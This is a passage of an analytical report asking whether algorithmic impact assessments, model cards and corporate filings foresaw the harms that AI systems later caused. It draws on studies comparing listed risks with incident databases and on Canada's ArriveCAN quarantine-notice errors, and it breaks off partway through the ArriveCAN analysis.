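# Did Impact Assessments Foresee the Harms That Algorithms Caused?

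## What impact assessments are and how to check them against events

An impact assessment is a document that sets out the harms a project or system might cause and how the people responsible will reduce them. Ideally they write it before the system goes into use. *A systematic review of artificial intelligence impact assessments* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition from the field's professional association, which also requires the work to happen while it is still possible to change or abandon the proposal.

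Impact assessments were first used for projects such as dams, roads and mines. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 made federal agencies describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them, and other governments followed. Later versions covered privacy and human rights. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments Report* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), from the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, proposed a framework similar to an environmental assessment for public agencies that use automated decision systems. Canada's federal government soon adopted the idea. AI companies meanwhile developed their own safety documents, which they publish alongside their models.

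Some of the systems that these documents describe have since harmed people, and regulators, courts, auditors, researchers and journalists have established how, so we can compare the warnings with what happened. The warnings and the later findings come from different people. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box*, a British research body's guide to ways of scrutinising algorithms, notes that a system's creators or buyers usually assess its risks before use, while audits usually come afterwards, from outsiders such as researchers, journalists and regulators.

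### The documents and who writes them

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) covers an automated decision system, meaning software that makes administrative decisions or helps officials make them. The main example comes from Canada, where the 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to fill in a questionnaire before it uses such a system. The score determines which safeguards the department must adopt. The department must publish the result, so both its managers and the public can use it.

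Under Article 35 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and the UK law derived from it, any organisation that decides how to use personal data must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts a use likely to bring a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The organisation describes the planned use, argues that it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to the people concerned and its measures to address those risks. If a high risk remains, it must consult the data protection regulator before it begins. It need not publish the DPIA, and outsiders often see one only after a freedom of information request or a lawsuit. US federal agencies write a similar document, the privacy impact assessment, under the E-Government Act of 2002, and must publish it where practicable.

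An equality impact assessment is an analysis of how a policy or tool will affect people with characteristics protected by discrimination law, such as race, sex, age or disability. British public bodies write one, usually while they are still deciding on the policy, to show that they have met the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010. That duty requires them to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality. It does not itself require a written assessment, but separate regulations for Scotland and Wales require public bodies to assess their policies and include duties to publish.

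A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with an AI model. It lists the model's intended uses, test results, limits and risks, mainly for engineers who may build on the model. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and developers adopted it as a custom without a law requiring it.

A system card is a long safety report that an AI company publishes when it releases a model or product. It describes what the company's testers found, including dangerous or unwanted behaviour, and which safeguards the company added. Customers, regulators, researchers and journalists read system cards. Companies began to publish them voluntarily. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of their assessment of catastrophic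 risk. The report may be part of a system card. The act reserves "catastrophic" for incidents such as those that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage, a threshold far above most of the harm that individual users suffer.

An AI register is a public list of the algorithms a government uses. The department that runs a system writes its entry, often after the system is already in use. Entries are much shorter than assessments, and how much they contain varies between registers. UK central government departments must file entries under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is government policy rather than statute. US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses.

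Even documents with the same name can differ a good deal. Stahl and colleagues searched for published guidance on how to assess the impact of AI, found 181 candidate documents up to 2021 and judged 38 of them to be real assessment schemes. Sixteen came from academic institutions, nine from public bodies and five from companies or industry groups. Some were elaborate procedures, others short blog posts or spreadsheets. The review found some overlap among them but no full agreement on content or structure. A harm may therefore be absent from an assessment because the assessors did not think of it or because the form they used had no question about it.

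### The duty in Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The broadest new duty to assess, Article 27 of the EU AI Act, has not yet taken effect. It requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk AI systems. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect and what specific harm those groups may suffer. They must also explain who will oversee the system and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must send the results to a regulator, and public authorities must also add a summary to an EU database.

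This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 by amending the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the regulation's preamble, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the new date covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Article 27, for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as policing, hiring and welfare.

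According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agency that installed a risk-scoring tool in 2026 and left it unchanged could therefore use it for about four years before the rules applied.

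Digital rights groups opposed the amendment. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of nine organisations, argues that the delay rewards companies for bringing systems to market early. EDRi welcomes the survival of the fundamental rights assessment. But the amended text lets an organisation refer to its DPIA for matters that the DPIA already covers, and EDRi fears that organisations will do this instead of carrying out the new assessment, although the two differ in scope. A DPIA concerns harm linked to personal data, and in EDRi's experience most organisations concentrate on data security when they write one. Some harms come instead from the automation itself or from data about no identifiable person.

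The groups also object to a change in the EU database. A provider may decide that its own system poses no significant risk, even though it is used in a high-risk field. The provider must still register the system, but according to EDRi it no longer has to publish its reasons or name the countries where it sells the system. The preamble's justification is that the shorter entry is more proportionate and that national authorities can still ask for the provider's full reasoning, but researchers and journalists have no right to ask for it.

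In an April 2025 memorandum, the White House Office of Management and Budget directed US federal agencies to complete an impact assessment for "high-impact" AI. Agencies decide for themselves which systems qualify.

### Six outcomes and a worked example

Suppose a city's housing office buys software to rank applicants for social housing and writes an assessment that lists ten risks. Over the next three years, four of the ten occur. Investigators establish six harms in all, so two were not on the list. The table sorts these results into the six possible outcomes of such a check.

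| Outcome | Meaning | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseen | The authors named the harm, who would suffer it and roughly how it would come about, and it happened | Three risks. One warning was that people who move often would rank too low, because the software reads gaps in an address history as missed rent |
| Partly foreseen | The authors named the general kind of harm but not the people affected or the way it came about | One risk. The authors wrote "bias"; the software then ranked down disabled applicants who had asked for adapted flats |
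| Missed | The harm happened and the document did not mention it | Two harms. One was that staff stopped reading appeals because they trusted the ranking |
| Averted | The authors named the harm, and the office changed or stopped the system before the harm spread | Two risks. After a test, the office removed nationality from the data |
| Unrealised | The authors named the harm and nobody has found evidence of it | Four risks |
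| Not assessed | The organisation deployed the system without the assessment that should have covered the harm | None so far. The label would apply if the office began to use the software for evictions without a new assessment |

The list contained four of the six harms that occurred, which gives a recall of 67%. Four of its ten warnings came true, which gives a precision of 40%. Both figures count the partly foreseen harm as foreseen. Without it, recall drops to three of six (50%) and precision to three of ten (30%).

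Neither fraction means much alone. Suppose a cautious lawyer replaces the ten risks with 200, copied from a catalogue of every known software failure. The list now includes all six harms, so recall rises to 100%, but precision falls to six in 200, or 3%. The head of the housing office, who has the budget for perhaps five safeguards, can't tell from the list which five to choose. The list is also so general that it would apply equally well to a traffic-light controller.

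A short list can be just as uninformative if its wording is vague. The sentence "the system may produce unfair outcomes" would fit almost any discrimination the software might cause, and no event could contradict it. A testable version would say that applicants who have moved more than three times in five years have a 30% chance of ranking at least 100 places too low during the first year, because the software mistakes gaps in their records for missed rent. An auditor would then know whose records to compare and over what period, and an engineer would know what to repair. If those applicants do lose places, but because of a typing error at the front desk, the warning gave the wrong cause and predicted the harm partly by luck.

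The stated likelihood matters because a warning that a harm "may" happen is compatible with every result. A 30% chance is also compatible with either result in a single case, but about 30 of every 100 such warnings should come true. Weather forecasters have long graded their probabilities with the Brier score. For each forecast, they subtract 1 from the stated probability if the event happened, or 0 if it did not, and square the difference. The score is the average of those squares, and lower is better.

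Two authors could both list the housing office's ten risks but assign them different probabilities. If the first gave 80% to each of the four that occurred and 10% to each of the other six, the score would be (4 × 0.04 + 6 × 0.01) / 10 = 0.022. If the second gave 40% to every risk, the score would be (4 × 0.36 + 6 × 0.16) / 10 = 0.24, about eleven times worse. Their lists would have the same recall and precision, but only the first author's probabilities would have helped the office set priorities. The score omits the two harms that neither author listed, so a reader has to count those separately.

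Some scholars would object that impact assessments are not meant to predict harms. Stahl and colleagues conclude that they work best as a means to stimulate reflection and discussion about a system's consequences. On that view, an assessment full of warnings that never came true may still have been useful if the discussion led to a better design. This objection is reasonable for a private working paper, but weaker when an organisation publishes the assessment, or gives it to a regulator, as evidence that it understands the risks and has them under control. That assurance depends on whether the assessment identified the right risks.

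### Audits of environmental predictions

Environmental assessments have been checked this way for longer. Since the 1980s, researchers in several countries have compared the predicted impacts of finished projects with the measured ones. The Australian ecologist Ralf Buckley published one of the most cited of these audits in 1991. According to *Who's Assessing the Assessments?* (*Canadian Consulting Engineer*, 2000), he reviewed 181 Australian impact statements and found that the predictions were on average less than 50% accurate, with a few wrong by a factor of more than 100.

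An error by a factor of 100 is possible only when the prediction is a quantity, such as a volume of dust or a concentration of salt, so Buckley's percentage describes how close predicted amounts were to measured ones. The magazine compares it to a coin flip, which wrongly treats it as the share of predictions that proved right. A forecast can get the quantity badly wrong and still identify the right problem.

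A later British audit, *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* (2000), did count right and wrong predictions. The researchers tried to check 865 predictions from 28 projects through site visits, interviews and documents, but could test only 488 (56%). They judged 383 of those (79%) accurate or nearly accurate and 105 inaccurate. They could not test the other 377, mainly because data were missing, the wording was vague or ambiguous, or the outcome depended on the passage of time. The 383 accurate or nearly accurate predictions were 44% of all 865.

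The same researchers found only six impacts that nobody had predicted. EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, agrees in *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment* that assessments rarely miss an impact completely but often overestimate or underestimate its size. Its members write many of these assessments, but it has no obvious motive to admit that they often get the size wrong. Environmental assessors thus seem to be good at identifying the kind of impact and much weaker at estimating its extent. The same may not be true for algorithms, because people have built quarries and bypasses for a long time and know that they bring noise, dust and traffic, whereas an assessor of new software may have no earlier case to consult.

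The most common complaint about impact assessments is vague wording. A volume from the National Academies Press lists "vague and unverifiable predictions" among the faults of ecological assessment. *Precision of Impact Identification in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Reports* (Said, 2002) examined 50 reports on the premise that an assessment can serve its purpose only if it identifies impacts precisely. When American auditors checked forecasts in the 1980s, a good part of those they rated accurate passed mainly because the wording was too vague to be proved wrong. Reading a vague warning about an algorithm generously would inflate its accuracy score in the same way.

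Follow-up of any kind is also unusual. *Canadian Consulting Engineer* interviewed Ann Joyner, a Canadian environmental planner who used formulas to predict how far from homes a waste site should be. She seldom went back to ask the residents about the noise and dust, and clients do not pay for return visits. The magazine found better monitoring where a permit or regulation required it, as with water treatment projects.

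### Prevented harms and unexamined harms

Prevented harms do not appear in the record of harms, so judging warnings by outcomes alone penalises an organisation for acting on its own assessment. In the housing example, the office acted on two of its ten warnings, and an observer who sees only the outcomes will count both as false alarms. An observer who knows about the repairs would count six of the ten warnings as useful. If the office had acted on all ten and prevented every harm, its precision would be zero.

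Any organisation can claim to have prevented a harm that did not happen, so the claim needs evidence that the danger was real and that a specific change removed it: a dated test showing the fault, a record of the repair, and a second test showing that the repair worked.

Such evidence exists in some cases. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes one, though it came from an outside audit rather than a developer's assessment. In *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that classify faces by gender and found that all did worst on darker-skinned women. A year later, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on new versions of the programs and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7% and 30.4%. Without the first test, nobody could have told whether the programs had been repaired or had never had the fault.

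The second obstacle is that the list of known harms is incomplete, because a harm enters the public record only if someone notices it, investigates it and publishes the findings. *Canadian Consulting Engineer* describes complaints as a de facto form of monitoring after a project is finished, though an incomplete and unsystematic one. Complaints depend on people knowing that they have been harmed and by what. Residents can hear a nearby quarry, but an applicant whom software has moved down a housing list may never learn that the software exists.

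Professional investigators can miss harms too. The Ada Lovelace Institute explains that an outside test for bias needs a concrete hypothesis, such as a difference between men and women, and finding no such difference does not rule out other kinds of discrimination. Outside investigators also rely on external funding, which can influence what they investigate. Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI systems mostly from the news, so they can miss the same harms.

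Undetected harms can change the figures a lot. If two more harms occurred in the housing example that nobody had listed or examined, the true recall is four of eight, or 50%, rather than 67%. If instead one of the four unrealised risks occurred without anyone noticing, the true recall is five of seven and the true precision is five of ten. The direction of the error is hard to guess. Journalists may prefer harms that surprise their readers, which would make assessments look worse than they are. Investigators who start from a published assessment may look first for the risks it lists, which would make that assessment look better.

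## Risks listed in model cards compared with recorded incidents

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of developers' written warnings. It categorizes the risks named in the model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, and compares them with a list of risks compiled from research and with a database of AI incidents. Developers wrote mostly about bias and technical failure. Fraud and other deliberate misuse made up a far larger share of the incidents than of the warnings.

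### How the study worked

In July 2024 Rao and colleagues downloaded 461,181 model cards, which covered 60% of the models then on the site. They searched the cards for sections on risks, limitations, bias, ethics, misuse, responsibility or safety, and 64,116 cards (14%) had one. About 96% of these sections were exact copies of others. They kept the most downloaded card from each group of duplicates, which left 2,672 cards with unique risk text.

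The researchers used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to identify each risk and restate it as a short phrase, such as "underperforms on non-English languages". On a sample of 50 cards, its output matched that of human annotators 90% of the time. This process produced 3,588 distinct risks. The researchers then merged similar entries by hand, leaving the 2,863 that make up the catalogue named in the paper's title.

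GPT-4o also assigned each risk to one of seven categories from a scheme developed at MIT. Because its answers varied, the researchers ran every classification three times and kept a category only if it came up at least twice. Its categories matched human labels for 84% of a sample of 50 risks and for 83% of a list that MIT researchers had labelled. Many of the disputed risks fit more than one category. For example, GPT-4o classified a warning that AI-generated content could spread false information, bias and private data as misinformation, while the MIT researchers classified it as discrimination.

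Rao and colleagues took researchers' risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which then held 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks. They took the harms from the AI Incident Database, which held 869 incidents by January 2025. Contributors submit reports to the database, and volunteer editors review them. For developers' risks, Rao and colleagues counted every mention of a risk in the model cards, 37,401 in total. They included copies because they reasoned that the same risk or harm can also recur in the other two sources.

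| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and toxic content | 44% | about 40%, together with capability failures | 27% |
| Capability and safety failures | 37% | included above | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |
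| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |

The researchers' 40% is what remains after subtracting their other five categories from the total.

Among the common kinds of incident, malicious use shows the widest gap, in relative terms, between model cards and recorded incidents. Most malicious use falls under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation", which accounts for 15% of all incidents. Another 7% involve disinformation, surveillance or attempts to influence large numbers of people. In one fraud case, swindlers used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. The nearest warning that Rao and colleagues cite from a model card is that a text-to-video model "outputs realistic faces". This describes a feature that a swindler could use, but not the fraud or its victims, so the fraud would hardly qualify as even partly foreseen.

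Rao and colleagues suggest that such harms depend on human behaviour that developers find hard to predict. The particular scheme may be hard to predict, but the general danger was already known. According to one entry in the researchers' list, criminals were already using identities with photographs of people who do not exist. The researchers' share for malicious use is also only five percentage points below the incident share, so "blind spot" describes them much less well than it describes developers.

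A political deepfake could be classified as either malicious use or misinformation. Combining the two categories avoids this ambiguity and gives a combined share of 14% for developers, 23% for researchers and 35% for incidents. The three-point gap between developers and incidents on misinformation alone is too small to mean much when the labels are this uncertain.

### Copies and blank templates

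Of the 64,116 risk sections, 54,448 (85%) contained no real information about risk. In 52,983 of these, the developer had left Hugging Face's placeholder text unchanged. Most of the remaining 1,465 referred readers to another card. Only 9,668 cards, about 2% of all those downloaded, listed any risk.

Rao and colleagues compared their 2024 data with a snapshot of 32,111 cards from October 2022 and found that the share with a risk section had fallen from 17% to 14%. The average length of a unique section had dropped from 883 characters to 760. The first comparison understates the decline because it counts blank templates as risk sections. The share of cards that named at least one risk fell from 13% (4,179 cards) in 2022 to 2% in 2024.

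Rao and colleagues suspect that developers who adapt an existing model often reuse its card. The number of cards had also grown fourteenfold, and many of the new ones probably described experimental models that only their developers ever ran.

The subjects of the warnings also changed. Capability failures were the most common subject in 2022, and bias was the most common in 2024. Misinformation fell to about a third of its earlier share. Malicious use rose fourfold and the privacy and security category rose sixfold, but together they still made up only 7% of developers' warnings.

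Studies from 2026 suggest that widely used models have much fuller cards. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 (75%) included safety information. *Learning From the Best* (2026) similarly found that 12 of 18 popular cards discussed intended uses, limitations, risks or misuse. By contrast, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that just under 10% of about 98,000 models of all kinds had a safety risk assessment. The blank cards seem to belong mostly to models that few people use, and they provide little evidence of whether developers anticipated the harms that reached the news.

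A completed risk section can still be of little use. Rao and colleagues found many warnings as general as "makes mistakes" or "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models". Chae and colleagues found the same problem among the most popular models, whose developers often wrote that a model might produce harmful content but did not explain how they had tested it or when it failed. Among these models, the number of downloads was not meaningfully related to the amount of safety documentation. The developer mattered more. Meta and Google used many safety terms, while the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models contained few.

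Chae and colleagues also counted how many of the 500 cards mentioned certain subjects. Terms related to information security appeared in 288 cards, chemical, biological or nuclear dangers in 256, and bias in 183. This order differs from the one in the 2024 catalogue, and large developers may worry about different things from the average contributor. But a keyword search also counts words that have nothing to do with a warning, so the difference is weak evidence of a change.

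Several members of Rao's team also built a tool, described in *RiskRAG* (2025), that suggests risks to developers as they write model cards.

### What the comparison of shares leaves out

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers' concerns are well founded, because bias and capability failures make up just over half of the incidents. But they never match a model's card to the harm that the same model caused. Suppose only two models exist, a hiring program whose card lists fraud as a risk and a voice generator whose card lists bias. The hiring program then discriminates against women, and criminals use the voice generator to defraud people by impersonating their relatives. Fraud and bias would each make up half of the listed risks and half of the incidents, even though neither card listed the harm that its model caused.

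The shares must also add up to 100%, so a developer who adds three sentences about bias lowers the share for misuse without removing any warnings about it. Four percent of 37,401 mentions is about 1,500 warnings of malicious use, compared with about 190 such incidents. Many of those warnings are copies, but copying probably did not create the overall pattern, because Rao and colleagues report the same leading shares, 44% for bias and 37% for capability failures, for the catalogue without duplicates. Copying does make their confidence intervals too narrow, because the formula treats each mention as independent.

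The study does not establish whether the warnings came before the incidents. The database includes incidents that happened before many of the cards were written, so some developers may have taken their warnings from the news. The comparison therefore measures developers' attention to risks, which is related to foresight but easier to achieve.

Broad categories hide further mismatches between listed risks and recorded incidents. For example, the comparison counts a developer's warning and a robot accident as agreement because both fall under capability and safety failures. The developer warned that a model could not handle texts longer than 128 tokens, the fragments of words that a language model processes. In the accident, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers.

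Much of the mismatch could arise because the cards and the incidents concern different kinds of system. Language models account for 62% of the models on Hugging Face, while *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes typical entries in the incident database as ranging from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams. The developer of an email-sorting program can leave both out of its model card without overlooking a risk. Rao and colleagues had no "out of scope" label for such incidents. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which tests a security organisation's ranking of language-model risks against 6,639 incidents, uses one for harms such as those from a biased hiring tool or a surveillance drone.

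*RealHarm* (2025) offers a rough check, because it covers only failures of applications built on language models. It attributes 76% of them to flaws in the model, 15% to intentional abuse and 9% to technical faults. If 15% is a better comparison for most cards than 22%, the gap on misuse shrinks from 18 points to 11. A gap remains, but its exact size is uncertain because the two studies define misuse differently.

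Makers of image, voice and video generators have less of an excuse. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts the entries of the AI Incident Database, lists deepfake video generation as the most common purpose of the systems involved. A timeline from the same repository puts image, voice and video generation together at about half of reported incidents. Only 17% of the risks in Rao's catalogue concern models that produce anything other than text. Developers do seem to adjust their warnings to the type of model. Models that accept several kinds of input, such as text and pictures, accounted for 14% of the warnings about malicious use but only about 2% of all warnings, a difference hidden by the overall average of 4%.

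### Incident databases as a measure of harm

The share of each harm also depends on who classifies the incidents and which ones they include. Velázquez and colleagues (2024) used language models to classify 639 incidents by the type of harm, where it arose and who suffered it. Two of these researchers later worked on the model-card study. According to Rao and colleagues' summary of the results, most incidents arose from how people interacted with a system, and in the vast majority of cases the victim was the user. The most frequent harms were to people's autonomy and integrity, or came from toxic content and unfair portrayals.

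Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) reached a different result in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, for which they classified 499 incidents by hand. They found that malicious use was common and that most incidents harmed people who had not used the system. The two results can both be true, because Li, Bickersteth and colleagues included only systems that generate text, images, audio or video, while Velázquez and colleagues also counted other kinds of AI. A model card that advises users to check the output may protect them, but that advice doesn't help people who never used the system, such as a woman whose voice a stranger has cloned.

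Malicious use makes up an even larger share of incidents in more recent counts than the 22% in Rao's comparison. In the MIT AI Risk Repository tracker, it accounts for 35% of all incidents and 57% of those from 2025. Fraud, scams and manipulation account for 329 of the tracker's 426 malicious incidents, or about 27% of the whole database. *RiskNet* (2026) also draws on news reports, but it assigns 12% of its incidents to fraud and 18% to cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, a subcategory that is almost absent from Rao's figures. All of these shares are far above the developers' 4%. The finding that developers write too little about misuse therefore looks sound, though the size of the gap depends on the year and the collection.

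None of these databases can show how often a harm occurs. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count depends on how likely people are to report a harm, how many people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use causes harm. Reports of deepfake fraud could double because the tools became more dangerous, because twice as many people used them, or because editors became more interested.

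A table of shares also counts every entry equally, although one entry can stand for a single victim or for thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. The two from 2024 each recorded one person's death. They estimate that the twelve from 2025 represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, nearly all of them from composite entries such as one based on an OpenAI statement about its users.

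Some entries also describe harm that was not established. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), some definitions of an AI incident include harm that could have happened but did not, while others exclude it. When reports left the outcome unclear, Li and colleagues assumed the worst. For example, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down, and they classified the case as if the decision had been wrong.

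As Mengesha and colleagues point out, relying on news reports favours sudden, dramatic events covered in English and leaves out many harms that build up slowly. The databases that Li and colleagues used also define an incident as a single event, so editors have no date on which to enter a gradual loss of work for illustrators or a rise in carbon emissions. New reporting duties will not correct the public record soon. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but nobody has to publish those reports.

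Rao and colleagues use this gap to defend the researchers, who devoted 18% of their risks to social, economic and environmental harm, although such harm made up only 4% of incidents. They argue that the researchers were looking ahead, because systemic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace. That is plausible, but a low incident count cannot confirm it, and the same defence could be made of a wrong forecast. Employment figures or electricity use would provide a better test than the news. Rao and colleagues also interpret the gaps unevenly. They call a concern valid or forward-looking when experts give a harm more weight than it has among incidents, but call it a blind spot when experts give the harm less. If the database undercounts slow harms, it must overstate the share of other harms, including fraud, so the developers deserve some of the same allowance.

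### Matching incidents to a company's own warnings

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched individual incidents to earlier warnings from the companies involved, using filings to investors rather than model cards. Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must tell investors about their material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important, and may be liable if they mislead investors. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three databases and identified the companies that had provided or used each system. They sorted risks into 24 types and checked whether those companies had named the relevant type in the filings in force when the incident began. Language models did most of the labelling, and their labels closely matched a human's on a sample of 100 incidents.

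Suitable filings existed for 1,901 incidents. A company had named the type of risk beforehand in 852 of them (45%). Of the other 1,049 (55%), only 99 led to a later disclosure. Companies had named the relevant risk in advance for 62% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and security flaws, but for only 1% of harms to society, such as disinformation, damage to news media and the concentration of power. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the figures were 66% and zero. For 42% of fraud incidents, companies did not disclose the risk before or after the incident.

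These results support Rao's finding that companies and developers write more readily about technical failure than about misuse. The grading also depends on the categories. When Allmendinger and colleagues replaced their 24 types with seven broad domains, the share of incidents that companies never disclosed fell from 50% to 42%. Even with 24 types, a match required only the right type of harm, and almost half of the valid matches they checked relied on a sentence about the company's AI in general. Most of the 852 would therefore count as partly foreseen at best.

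The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never named fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, as companies added many more AI risks to their filings after the release of ChatGPT. But part of this improvement may come simply from longer lists, as with the cautious lawyer's 200 risks in the housing example. The study starts from incidents and does not count warnings that never came true, so it measures recall but not precision.

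Filings are also an imperfect guide to what a company foresaw. They are written for investors, so a company may leave out a harm to the public that it knows about because the harm costs the company nothing. Privately held developers are missing altogether, including OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

Misuse incidents are the hardest to match with company filings. They make up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901 that Allmendinger and colleagues could compare with filings. This is largely because the records of 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents do not identify any company that provided or used the AI. People cheated by a cloned voice rarely learn which program produced it, and without its name nobody can check what the developer had warned about.

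## ArriveCAN: Canada's border app and its algorithmic impact assessment

ArriveCAN was the app that travellers to Canada had to use during the COVID-19 pandemic. The agencies responsible, the fault and the people affected are all on record, unlike in many fraud cases. In June and July 2022, the app automatically sent quarantine orders to about 10,200 vaccinated travellers who were exempt from quarantine. Eight months earlier, the government had published an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) that rated the app's impact as moderate, partly because a border officer would correct mistakes.

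### How the questionnaire produces an impact level

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which sets administrative policy for federal departments, also sets Canada's rules for automated decisions. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) was the version in force when officials assessed ArriveCAN. The directive covers decisions that are made under legal powers and affect someone's rights, privileges or interests. It requires a department to update its algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) whenever the system's functions or scope change.

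The officials who assessed ArriveCAN in 2021 probably answered a shorter questionnaire than the current one, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's official guide, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. An earlier edition of the guide listed 51 and 34. One addition, dated to 2023 by the World Privacy Forum (2024), requires departments to consider the effects on particular groups, such as older or disabled people.

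The risk questions are worth up to 169 points, of which 55 concern the data the system uses, 52 its impact on people and the environment, and 62 the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The mitigation questions are worth up to 77 points, for measures such as consultation, data checks, audit trails and a way to appeal.

A department may deduct 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the mitigation points. Suppose a system scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which puts it in Level III. With 61 mitigation points (79%), it stays there. With 62, the department may take the deduction, which lowers the risk score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves the system to Level II.

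| Level | Score | Expected impact | Main requirements in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none; reversible and brief | No expert review and no special notice |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate; likely reversible and short-term | At least one form of expert review; a plain-language notice that a system helps to make the decision |
| III | 51–75% | High; can be hard to reverse | As for Level II, plus public documentation; a human must make the final decision; the department's most senior official must approve the system |
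| IV | 76–100% | Very high; irreversible | As for Level III, but with two forms of expert review or publication in a peer-reviewed journal, and approval by the Treasury Board |

The step from Level II to Level III matters most for the people affected, because a system may make decisions without direct human involvement only at Levels I and II.

The Secretariat acknowledges that risks are hard to anticipate fully during development. It advises departments to complete the form at the start of design and again before launch, then review it regularly. It also tells officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it may also give a department that knows little about its system a lower risk score than one that has studied it.

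### An assessment of one function

The Canada Border Services Agency began building ArriveCAN in March 2020 at the request of the Public Health Agency of Canada. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Investigation into the contracting practices of the Canada Border Services Agency* (2026), the app went live on 29 April 2020. It became compulsory for air travellers that November and at land crossings in February 2021. From July 2021 it also collected evidence of vaccination, because fully vaccinated travellers no longer had to quarantine for 14 days. By the time the government lifted its travel rules in October 2022, the border agency had issued 177 releases of the app and received more than 29 million submissions covering about 46 million travellers.

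The *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2021) came about 18 months after ArriveCAN's launch. A catalogue entry dates it to 15 October 2021, and the Open Government Portal lists the health agency as its publisher and 27 October as its release date. The assessment concerns "ArriveCAN Proof of Vaccination Recognition", the software that read the text in travellers' vaccination certificates. The scope given in the entry did not include how ArriveCAN worked out who was exempt from quarantine, sent instructions to travellers after they had entered the country or passed their data to the health agency.

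Matt Malone, a Canadian law professor, told a parliamentary committee that he knew of no other AIA for the app. In testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, he argued that the government had ignored its own directive twice, first by launching the app without an assessment and then by releasing significant updates without a new one. The directive covers only systems developed or procured after 1 April 2020, a few days after work on ArriveCAN began. The agencies could have cited that date in their defence, but it would be a weak excuse for functions added in 2021 and 2022, and the health agency weakened it further by filing an AIA at all.

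Officials placed the system in Level II, partly because of their answer on reversibility, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Erroneous quarantine notifications from ArriveCAN* (2023) quotes. They acknowledged that decisions about entry and quarantine could seriously affect a traveller, but they attributed that effect to the border officer's decision and described the app's own outputs as not "necessarily significant". They reasoned that if the app failed to recognise a certificate, an officer would inspect it by hand and decide what the traveller had to do. They concluded that "the impact of the platform's outputs is both reversible and brief in duration".

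Teresa Scassa, who holds a research chair in information law at the University of Ottawa, noticed that the AIA contradicted itself about human involvement. As she explained in Global News' *Experts warn ArriveCAN app could be violating constitutionally protected rights* (2022), one section stated that decisions "may be rendered without direct human involvement", while another stated that the app would only assist human decision-makers.

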